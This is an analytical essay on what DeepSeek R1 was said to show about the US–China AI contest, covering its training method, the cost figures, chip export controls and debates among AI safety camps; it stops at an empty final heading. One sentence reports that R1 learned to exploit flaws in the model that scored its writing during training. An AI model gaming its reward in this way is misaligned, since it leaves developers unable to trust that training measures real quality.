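# What DeepSeek R1 was said to prove about the US–China AI contest, and what later events showed

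## R1, the chip controls and the two camps in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem in text before answering. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 came close to o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it.

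The US had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. R1's release therefore set off an argument about whether the restrictions worked, whether the US still led China in AI, and whether a lead was the right goal. People concerned with AI safety took opposite sides, and some of what they said in January 2025 can now be compared with events up to December 2026.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

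DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a chat model without o1's long written reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading American chat models. It put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. It also mentioned R1 by name, because DeepSeek had already used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

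R1 followed about four weeks later. DeepSeek (2025) announced "performance on par with OpenAI-o1", released the model under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for access. It also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller ones run on a good laptop.

The scores below come from Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

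| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics for school students | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | competitive programming | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
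| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek measured R1's scores itself but copied o1's from OpenAI's reports because its researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so differences of a point or so mean little. The researchers also concede that their filter for leaked test questions could not catch paraphrases, which may have inflated scores on benchmarks released before 2024. The scores indicate rough parity in mathematics and contest programming, with o1 clearly ahead on factual recall and on one of the two software engineering tests.

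Outside evidence from the first week points the same way. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after the site corrected for style. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, judged R1 "a notch below o1" in *On DeepSeek’s r1*, and further behind o1 Pro, a more expensive version. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, but not released it. So R1 came near the frontier, the most capable models then in existence, but did not reach it.

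R1 caused a stir even though it was slightly worse than o1. One reason, according to the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, is that when OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, many observers assumed its method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. DeepSeek took about four months to produce a comparable model, and did so before Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta had publicly matched o1. CSIS adds that the fall in cost fitted a long trend, and that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory delivered it.

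By 26 January DeepSeek's app was the top free download in Apple's US store, just ahead of ChatGPT. The next day, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, fell 17%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called the biggest one-day drop for any US company. Fortune (2025) reported steep falls at other chip companies too, including more than 15% at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Investors mainly feared that R1 needed far fewer chips than American models, according to Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later*. That would mean a smaller market for chips than they had expected.

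### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in two stages. The first was pretraining, in which a network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. DeepSeek had already done this for V3, whose base version has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely.

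DeepSeek first applied the second stage on its own, with no human-written solutions to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* sets out the procedure, which goes like this for each question:

1. The training program picks a problem whose answer a computer can check. For mathematics this means a final number or expression. For programming it means code that must pass a set of tests.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer last.
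3. A simple rule scores every attempt: 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a reward for keeping to the required layout. No part of the score depends on whether the reasoning is sound.
4. The program compares each attempt with the others in its group.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely, with a limit on how far one adjustment can go.

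The comparison in step 4 is a short formula. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, then attempt $i$ has the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the layout reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. Problems therefore help most when the model solves them only some of the time.

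DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization. The older standard method trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will score. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average score instead, so it needs no second network and uses less compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI models.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of this. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*. Its written reasoning grew longer during training, and late in the process it began to use the word "wait" far more often as it went back over earlier steps. DeepSeek's researchers highlighted this "aha moment". Mowshowitz found it unsurprising, because the text such models learn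 from is full of basic problem-solving strategies. The researchers' own account partly supports him. They write that V3's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen good solutions the base model could already produce.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one answer, and its reasoning was hard to follow. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning again, now with a reward for staying in one language. Next, it trained the base model on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems for which it had kept only correct solutions. Finally, it ran a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless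 answers.

The extra training after R1-Zero improved how well people would like the model's answers much more than it improved its mathematics. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME. The score fell to 59.0% after training on the readable examples and ended at 79.8%, so most of the mathematical ability was there before the extra training. On AlpacaEval, which measures how well people would like the answers, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

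Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe needs a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it had no dependable way to mark them. For tasks such as writing, it had to use another model to score answers, and it kept that part of the training short because R1 learned to exploit the scorer's flaws.

None of this required secret knowledge, and Ball concluded that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". Chip exports can be controlled, however, and the US government had been trying to control them for more than two years.

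### What the export controls barred

The export controls in this debate are US rules that restrict selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three sets of these rules matter for January 2025.

The first of the chip controls dates from 7 October 2022. It barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. That ruled out Nvidia's A100, then the market leader, and the coming H100. Officials expected China to be left with a chip from 2017, because designing a new one normally takes years. According to CSIS, Nvidia moved faster by modifying the finished A100. It blew tiny electrical fuses on the chip, a technique meant for isolating manufacturing defects, to slow its connections to just under the limit without reducing its processing power. Nvidia called this version the A800, and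 with slightly more redesign it turned the H100 into the H800. Both were legal to sell in China and nearly as good as the originals.

The second set of controls, in October 2023, extended the limits to the A800 and H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, most of a year before it closed the gap. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the twelve months to the end of October 2023, though that includes chips of little use for AI. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. People in this debate call the H100, H800, H20 and later H200 "Hopper chips", after Nvidia's name for the generation. DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, but what other chips it owned is disputed.

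The third set of controls came on 13 January 2025, a week before R1. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" kept the ban on China and extended licensing to most of the world. A few close allies could still buy freely, while most other countries faced limits on advanced chip imports. The framework also restricted exports of the most capable closed models' weights. Companies had until May to comply, so it had no effect on R1. Ball, who supported the controls on China, worried that the framework might push countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates towards Chinese chips. The decision about the framework passed to Donald Trump's second administration, which took office the day R1 was released.

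### The two camps and their readings of R1

Among people concerned with AI safety, hawks believe the US must keep a lead over China, chiefly by denying it chips. They usually reason that a developer can stop to repair a dangerous system only if its rivals are well behind. Cooperation advocates believe safety depends more on agreements or shared work with China than on a lead over it. They argue that the effort to stay ahead makes both countries hurry, and that a lead wouldn't protect the US from an accident in China.

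The camps also differ over whether to describe AI development as a race that either the US or China will win. CSIS writes of "winning the AI race against China", while cooperation advocates tend to see the phrase as part of the problem.

Plenty of commentators belong to neither camp. Ball defended the chip controls, but for the sake of economic and military strength, and he criticised proposals from the AI safety community to ban the most capable open-weight models. Investors had their own concerns. Between all of them, eight readings of R1 were in circulation:

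- R1 made frontier AI cheap, so that a small company could now do what had taken the American giants far more money.
- R1 proved that the export controls had failed, since China had built a near-frontier model in spite of them.
- R1 proved that the controls had to be tightened, since DeepSeek had relied on chips that a badly drawn rule let through.
- R1 showed that China was catching up and that the American lead might soon be gone.
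- R1 was largely a copy, and owed its ability to the outputs of American models.
- R1 showed that Chinese developers would neglect safety in order to release strong models quickly.
- R1 showed that calling AI development a race misleads people about what is happening and makes the dangers worse.
- R1 made pacing impossible (pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up), because American restraint would achieve nothing once others could build such models and give them away.

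### When a later event tests a prediction

Someone looking back from the end of 2026 can find an event that seems to fit almost any of these readings. Such an event is weak evidence unless it could also have turned out in a way that contradicted the reading, which requires three things.

The claim needs a date, so that readers can tell it was made before the event. It has to name something observable, such as a benchmark score, a sales figure or a signed agreement, that people can look up and agree on even if they disagree about policy. The other camp must also have expected something different, because an event that both camps expected gives nobody a reason to change sides.

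"The gap is narrowing" fails on the last point because it could not settle anything between the two camps, even if it came true. Suppose a forecaster had written in January 2025 that the best Chinese model would be closer to the best American one in two years' time. That claim has a date and people can measure the gap, so it would be worth checking for its own sake. But if it proved correct, both camps would take it as support. A hawk would argue that the lead is slipping, so the US must cut off the chips faster, while a cooperation advocate would argue that the US should negotiate because a lead that cannot be held is no basis for safety.

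Ball's claim comes closer to a real test. On 28 January 2025 he wrote that the gap between the two countries "could widen yet again" as Nvidia's next generation of chips spread through American data centres. Someone who believed that the controls had already failed, or that large amounts of compute no longer mattered, would not have expected that. But because Ball wrote "could", no outcome would contradict him. The claim would meet all three conditions if it said "will" and gave a year, though a wider gap might still have causes other than the chips.

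## The claim that R1 made frontier AI cheap

R1 moved share prices because of what people thought it showed about the cost of AI. DeepSeek had apparently trained V3, the model R1 was built on, for about $5.6 million, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put at "1/50th of the costs of other comparable models". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 that training his company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Many people concluded that $6 million was now enough to build a frontier model, and that AI companies would need fewer chips and spend less. V3 was cheap to train, but neither conclusion has held up well.

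### What the $5.6 million covers

The figure is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for the final training run. DeepSeek counted the hours its H800s had run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used the same price for R1's training, but didn't publish that cost until September 2025, with the *Nature* version of its paper. The table's figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the updated *DeepSeek-R1*.

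| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: making the training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

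The reported training cost of V3 is not an amount anyone paid, because DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The figure also excludes salaries and earlier research, including "ablation" experiments, in which a developer changes one part of the design at a time to see what it contributes. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of these exclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which listed the exclusions right after the total, while it was mostly other people who left them out when repeating the figure.

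The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 caused similar confusion. It covers only the work of turning the V3 base model into R1, which is 5% of the combined total. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* says the figure appears to have "completely shot down" a 2024 suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that training one model might eventually cost $100 billion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds the roughly $6 million spent on V3. The $294,000 also leaves out trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips.

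Within those limits, the V3 figure is believable. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which saves a lot of computation by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of this size and estimates about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The low cost can therefore be explained without assuming a hidden breakthrough or a false report.

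### Amodei's reply

Amodei published a detailed answer on 29 January 2025. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and argues for tighter chip controls, so he had two reasons to downplay R1. His argument is still worth examining carefully because it uses numbers that other people can replace with their own.

A company that spends more on training gets a better model, and the improvement is fairly smooth. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better algorithms and chips lower the cost of every level of ability, so if they double efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million. Amodei guessed that these gains together were cutting the cost of any given level of ability about fourfold every year. If so, a low price is surprising only if it is well below the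 trend for a model of that date and ability.

He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, in three steps:

1. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote his essay. At fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper by then.
2. V3 was worse than Sonnet. Amodei put the difference at a factor of two on the scaling curve, which means that half of Sonnet's training budget would have bought a model of V3's quality. He thought this generous to DeepSeek.
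3. Multiplying the two factors, a price about eight times below Sonnet's would be "totally normal".

As a formula, if Sonnet cost $C$, efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, $t$ years have passed and the quality gap is a factor $q$, then

$$\text{expected cost of V3} = \frac{C}{g^{t} \times q}$$

Amodei disclosed only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, then with $g = 4$, $t = 1$ and $q = 2$, V3 should have cost $3.75 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, somewhat more than the trend implied. If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 was almost exactly on trend, and if it cost $90 million, V3 cost half what the trend implied. "A few" tens of millions could mean any of these, so Amodei's verdict that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that" depends on a number he did not give. The other inputs are also uncertain. The fourfold rate is his guess, the factor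 of two is his rough judgement, and a full year overstates the gap between the two training runs, because DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. With a nine-month gap and a Sonnet cost of $30 million, V3 should have cost $5.3 million, close to what DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek looks better in a comparison that uses only public numbers. Meta spent 30.84 million H100 hours on Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, on slightly better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates the Llama model as no better than V3. Meta released it five months before V3, and even a full year of Amodei's trend would account for at most a factor of four. Even if Anthropic could privately have done as well, V3 was far cheaper than the best-documented American model of similar quality, though by a factor of 11 rather than 50.

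### The same arithmetic with other estimates

Amodei's fourfold annual rate was a guess, but a reasonable one. He started from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), written at OpenAI while he worked there. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months up to 2019, a gain of 1.68 times a year. Amodei thought progress had sped up since, and he also counted better hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives more recent estimates of about threefold a year for algorithms and 1.3-fold for hardware performance per dollar. Multiplied together, these give 3.9-fold a year, which is close to his estimate.

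A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability $C_m$ depends on its training compute $F_m$ like this:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year and $k$ averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year. This estimate counts only better algorithms, not cheaper hardware.

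The estimate of $k$ is very uncertain because it comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately give annual gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times. With error margins included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The table below applies each rate to V3, keeping Amodei's factor of two for quality, a gap of one year and the assumed $30 million for Sonnet.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Expected cost of V3 | Sonnet's cost if V3 was exactly on trend |
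|---|---|---|
| 1× (bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues) | $15 million | $11 million |
| 1.68× (Hernandez and Brown) | $8.9 million | $19 million |
| 4× (Amodei) | $3.8 million | $45 million |
| 6× (central estimate in Ho and colleagues) | $2.5 million | $67 million |
| 50× (top of the range in Ho and colleagues) | $0.3 million | $558 million |

V3 cost about twice what the trend implied if the sixfold estimate is right, which strengthens Amodei's case. But the same research allows values that would put V3 well ahead of the trend, so the arithmetic doesn't establish whether DeepSeek was ahead. It does show that a price several times lower than a year-old model's was not unusual.

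Later American models are better evidence, because Amodei had predicted that American companies would "soon follow suit". In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model. Training it took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), about a quarter fewer GPU hours than V3 took. DeepSeek also wasn't alone in keeping the second stage, which produced R1 from V3, cheap. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $530,000 on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, using 512 H800s for three weeks. Amodei had written that DeepSeek's second stage "was probably very cheap" eight months before the company published the cost.

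The price of using models was also falling long before R1. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a drop of more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024 in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Companies kept buying more chips throughout that period.

### Why spending rose

Amodei, who called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", thought companies want the best model they can afford. When efficiency doubles, a company with $100 million to spend still spends it all, but on a better model. It may well spend more, because each dollar now buys more ability. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The investors who sold Nvidia would have been right if companies wanted a model of fixed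 quality, because the company could then have saved $50 million.

The two sides had made opposite predictions about demand for chips. Whatever R1 did to the price of a given model, that demand kept growing after its release. Nvidia's revenue rose from $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, the month R1 was released, to about $216 billion in the next. Between 2024 and 2025, capital spending rose from about $52 billion to $91 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and from $39 billion to $72 billion at Meta. Most of that money went on servers and data centres, many of them in the US, and early in 2026 both companies announced plans to spend far more that year.

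The result supports Amodei's forecast more strongly than his explanation. Spending might have risen just as fast without DeepSeek. Sales figures also combine chips for training with chips for serving customers, and his argument was mainly about training. In an early comment on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a copy of his essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why anyone expected such enormous revenue for Nvidia if nearly frontier models cost only $10 million to $100 million to train. Amodei partly answers this in the essay by pointing out that AI companies own many more chips than they use for their best-known models, and use the rest for research and for larger models that aren't ready yet.

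The growth in chip sales counts against the view that cheap training had ended the need for large amounts of compute. It doesn't favour either camp in the safety debate, because an advocate of cooperation could expect that growth as easily as a hawk could.

### Whether algorithms matter more than chips

Amodei also made a narrower prediction, that companies would put the savings into training "multi-billion dollar models". Evidence on this came from his own company on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes a history of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took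 less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took much less. 机器之心, a Chinese technology news site, covers the rest of Kaplan's argument in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

V3 took about $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the formulas above, so a run at Kaplan's limit is about 34 times larger and would cost roughly $190 million at V3's cost per operation. This conversion is crude, and newer chips would lower the cost, but it suggests that the final training runs of most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost nowhere near billions of dollars. Total spending rose as Amodei expected, but much of it evidently went to things other than final training runs.

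The largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying on LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ for a run that Anthropic had postponed to January 2027. At V3's cost per operation, the postponed run would cost nearly $3 billion, so Amodei's multi-billion-dollar models may just be arriving later than he expected.

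Reinforcement learning is one way to make a model more capable without a larger pretraining run. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's o1 and the older GPT-4o predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning in much the same way to turn V3 into R1.

Kaplan's account is awkward for hawks because it makes the final training run look easier to carry out. At V3's efficiency, 50,000 H800s could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 80 days. DeepSeek reportedly owned that many Hopper chips in January 2025, although the report is disputed and some of the chips were weaker than H800s. Kaplan also suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in one run. If the decisive ingredient is a set of ideas, which spread through papers,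 open models and staff who change jobs, export controls do not stop it from reaching China.

Efficiency gains are also a problem for advocates of cooperation, because many proposals for an international agreement would have inspectors count chips, on the theory that nobody can train a dangerous model without a cluster too large to hide. The commenter backslashN wrote that Kaplan's figures looked like "really bad news" for such plans, and another commenter added that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He estimated that even with the efficiency gains of 2026, a developer would need about $10^{26}$ operations to match Fable 5.

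But Kaplan also wrote that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which gives hawks a reply. Developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and more chips to generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A company with ten times the compute can try many more ideas before its final training run, so a small final run may follow a very large research effort. The $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded such research.

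Some ideas also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, the design V3 uses. It might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of $10^{20}$ operations, but by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. Davidson was writing about whether AI could speed up its own development, but the point also applies to China, where a developer short of chips could test such an idea on a small model, see almost no benefit and drop it. This scale dependence also makes the sixfold estimate less certain, because Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check whether algorithms improve faster at larger scales and had to assume that they don't.

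DeepSeek's chief executive seems to agree that chips matter. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. On balance, I think Kaplan's account weakens the simple hawkish argument that China can't train a frontier model without a vast cluster, but not the argument that limits on chips hold China back more slowly.

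In that version, a shortage of chips lets Chinese companies run fewer experiments, so they discover good algorithms later than their American rivals and fall behind.

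## The claim that R1 proved the export controls had failed

Because DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after the US began restricting chip sales to China, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Some argued that the controls had backfired, because a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to become more inventive. R1 is weak evidence for either conclusion, since by DeepSeek's account it was trained on chips that the first version of the controls had left legal. DeepSeek's experience over the next two years is better evidence. It shows that the company was short of chips and that the shortage pushed it towards Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips.

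### The argument that scarcity helped China

The fullest version of the argument is Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary that the Washington think tank published nine days after R1's release. It goes like this:

1. American AI companies could buy almost as many chips as they could pay for, so they had little reason to use them efficiently.
2. The controls denied Chinese companies that option. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't improve their models by filling more buildings with the best chips, so they looked for training methods that needed less compute.
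3. They found such methods, and V3 and R1 were the result.
4. China will eventually make leading chips of its own. It will then have plenty of compute as well as the efficient methods.

The commentary also mentions two older weaknesses of the controls: the black market in chips and the renting of chips in other countries. It recommends that the US try to outpace China through investment and light regulation. This assumes that the US should stay ahead, so it is not a cooperation advocate's position. But advocates of cooperation can still use the argument, because denying China chips looks much less attractive if it speeds China up.

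V3's design supports the second and third steps. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow connections, such as the H800. A company with H100s would have had less reason to work around slow connections. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the chip shortage "likely catalysed some of these innovations".

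So the controls probably influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But that doesn't show that the controls backfired, which would mean China ended up further ahead than it would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

### Replies from defenders of the controls

In January 2025, the policy researchers Heim and Huang argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that it was too early to judge the controls. They said real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, when the US barred exports of the H800 to China. Even then, Chinese companies kept the chips they already had. Heim and Huang expected the controls to matter when those companies needed to upgrade or expand their data centres.

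The argument that it is too early to tell can protect any policy from criticism indefinitely, but Heim and Huang paired it with a prediction that people could check. They noted that sudden surges in use had disrupted the services of AI companies with more compute than DeepSeek, and predicted that DeepSeek would struggle with such a surge too.

Ball argued instead that R1 was the wrong thing to look at. He thought the controls were meant to deny China an "AI computing ecosystem", meaning enough chips to serve AI to millions or billions of people. He expected the economic and military benefits to come from that wide use. The controls were never likely, in his view, to stop one company from building a model that reached a particular test score. Heim and Huang similarly wrote that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to run models for users. Running models also produces training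 data for later ones, so a shortage of chips for serving users can slow research.

Ball describes a more modest purpose for the controls than officials seem to have hoped for in 2022, when they expected Chinese companies to be left with a chip from 2017. The first version of the controls failed by the officials' standard. But Ball's standard is still useful for judging later events, because he set it before they happened.

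Other defenders disputed that scarcity had caused the efficiency. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim wrote with Ashley Lin, points out that American companies also work constantly to get more out of each chip, and that a shortage limits the experiments a company can run. If having less compute led to better ideas, Lin and Heim argue, start-ups with very few chips should be leading the field, rather than companies that have spent over $500 million on them. Their argument isn't quite decisive, because a moderate shortage might focus a company's efforts even if a severe one would cripple it.

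DeepSeek's history also fits the backfire argument poorly. Its parent company, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions on them. Heim and Huang think that DeepSeek needed that much compute to find its efficient methods by trial and error. CSIS adds that High-Flyer was obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed, because fast trading depends on it.

Amodei went furthest, writing that DeepSeek's researchers "were not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" and that their innovations came mainly from talent, not from the controls. RAND accepted that DeepSeek was short of chips but denied that this had helped, whereas Amodei denied that the shortage was large. If DeepSeek had nearly as much compute as its American rivals, the controls did not cause its efficiency, but they had not held the company back much either, which is a problem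 for defenders of the controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had also complained about chip bans in 2024, which fits poorly with Amodei's account.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

Amodei based his claim on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, though he warned that the report might be wrong. The number comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that they "believe" DeepSeek had access to about that many. The table gives the firm's estimates, with the number of H20s as CSIS reports it.

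| Chip | When Chinese companies could legally buy it | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (older than Hopper) | until October 2022 | 10,000 |
| H800 | until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H100 | never | 10,000 |
| H20 | still legal in January 2025 | 30,000 |

The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked its sale, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, so DeepSeek had time to buy thousands legally. Of the chips in the table, only the H100s would suggest a breach of the rules. Someone may have smuggled them into China, but DeepSeek could also have rented them abroad, which the rules then allowed. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.

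The estimate of 50,000 chips is not very firm. CSIS says it rests on anonymous industry sources. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading, and that DeepSeek had "orders for many more" H20s, so it's unclear how many had arrived. As people repeated the estimate, they changed the type of chip. Amodei told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and later corrected himself, while Heim and Huang wrote of 50,000 H800s. Either version would make DeepSeek much better equipped than the original estimate does.

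Beliūnas (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* that Liang later gave investors a lower figure of 20,000 chips. That would match the SemiAnalysis estimate if Liang counted only the H100s and H800s, but it could also mean that the estimate was too high.

Even if the figure of 50,000 chips is right, it overstates DeepSeek's training capacity. According to RAND, the H100 has 6.7 times the computational performance of the H20, so 30,000 H20s could do about as much computation as 4,500 H100s. Adding the 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s gives the equivalent of about 24,500 H100s, or about half of 50,000. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. Measured in computation, the gap would be closer to four to six times, which makes it harder to accept that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than they were. The gap would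 be smaller for serving users, because the H20 is better at running models than at training them.

V3 needed only a small part of this stock. The reported run equals 57 days of continuous work on 2,048 H800s. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reports a calculation that DeepSeek's methods could have achieved the stated efficiency on the stated chips. The paper found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, but it could not confirm that DeepSeek used those chips, because a finished model reveals little about the hardware used to train it. A proper check would require buying H800s, rebuilding DeepSeek's software and measuring the speed, which would be slow and expensive.

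So V3 can be explained without assuming smuggling, as can R1, which took far less computation on top of it. Lin and Heim argue that if the US had barred the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s and would have found training much harder. By their ratio, the same run on 2,048 H20s would have taken about 380 days. But about 14,000 H20s could have finished it in the original 57 days, and by the SemiAnalysis estimate DeepSeek had or had ordered twice that many. This calculation is crude because it ignores differences in memory and connections, but it suggests that a faster ban would have made V3 more expensive rather than impossible.

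### DeepSeek's shortages after R1

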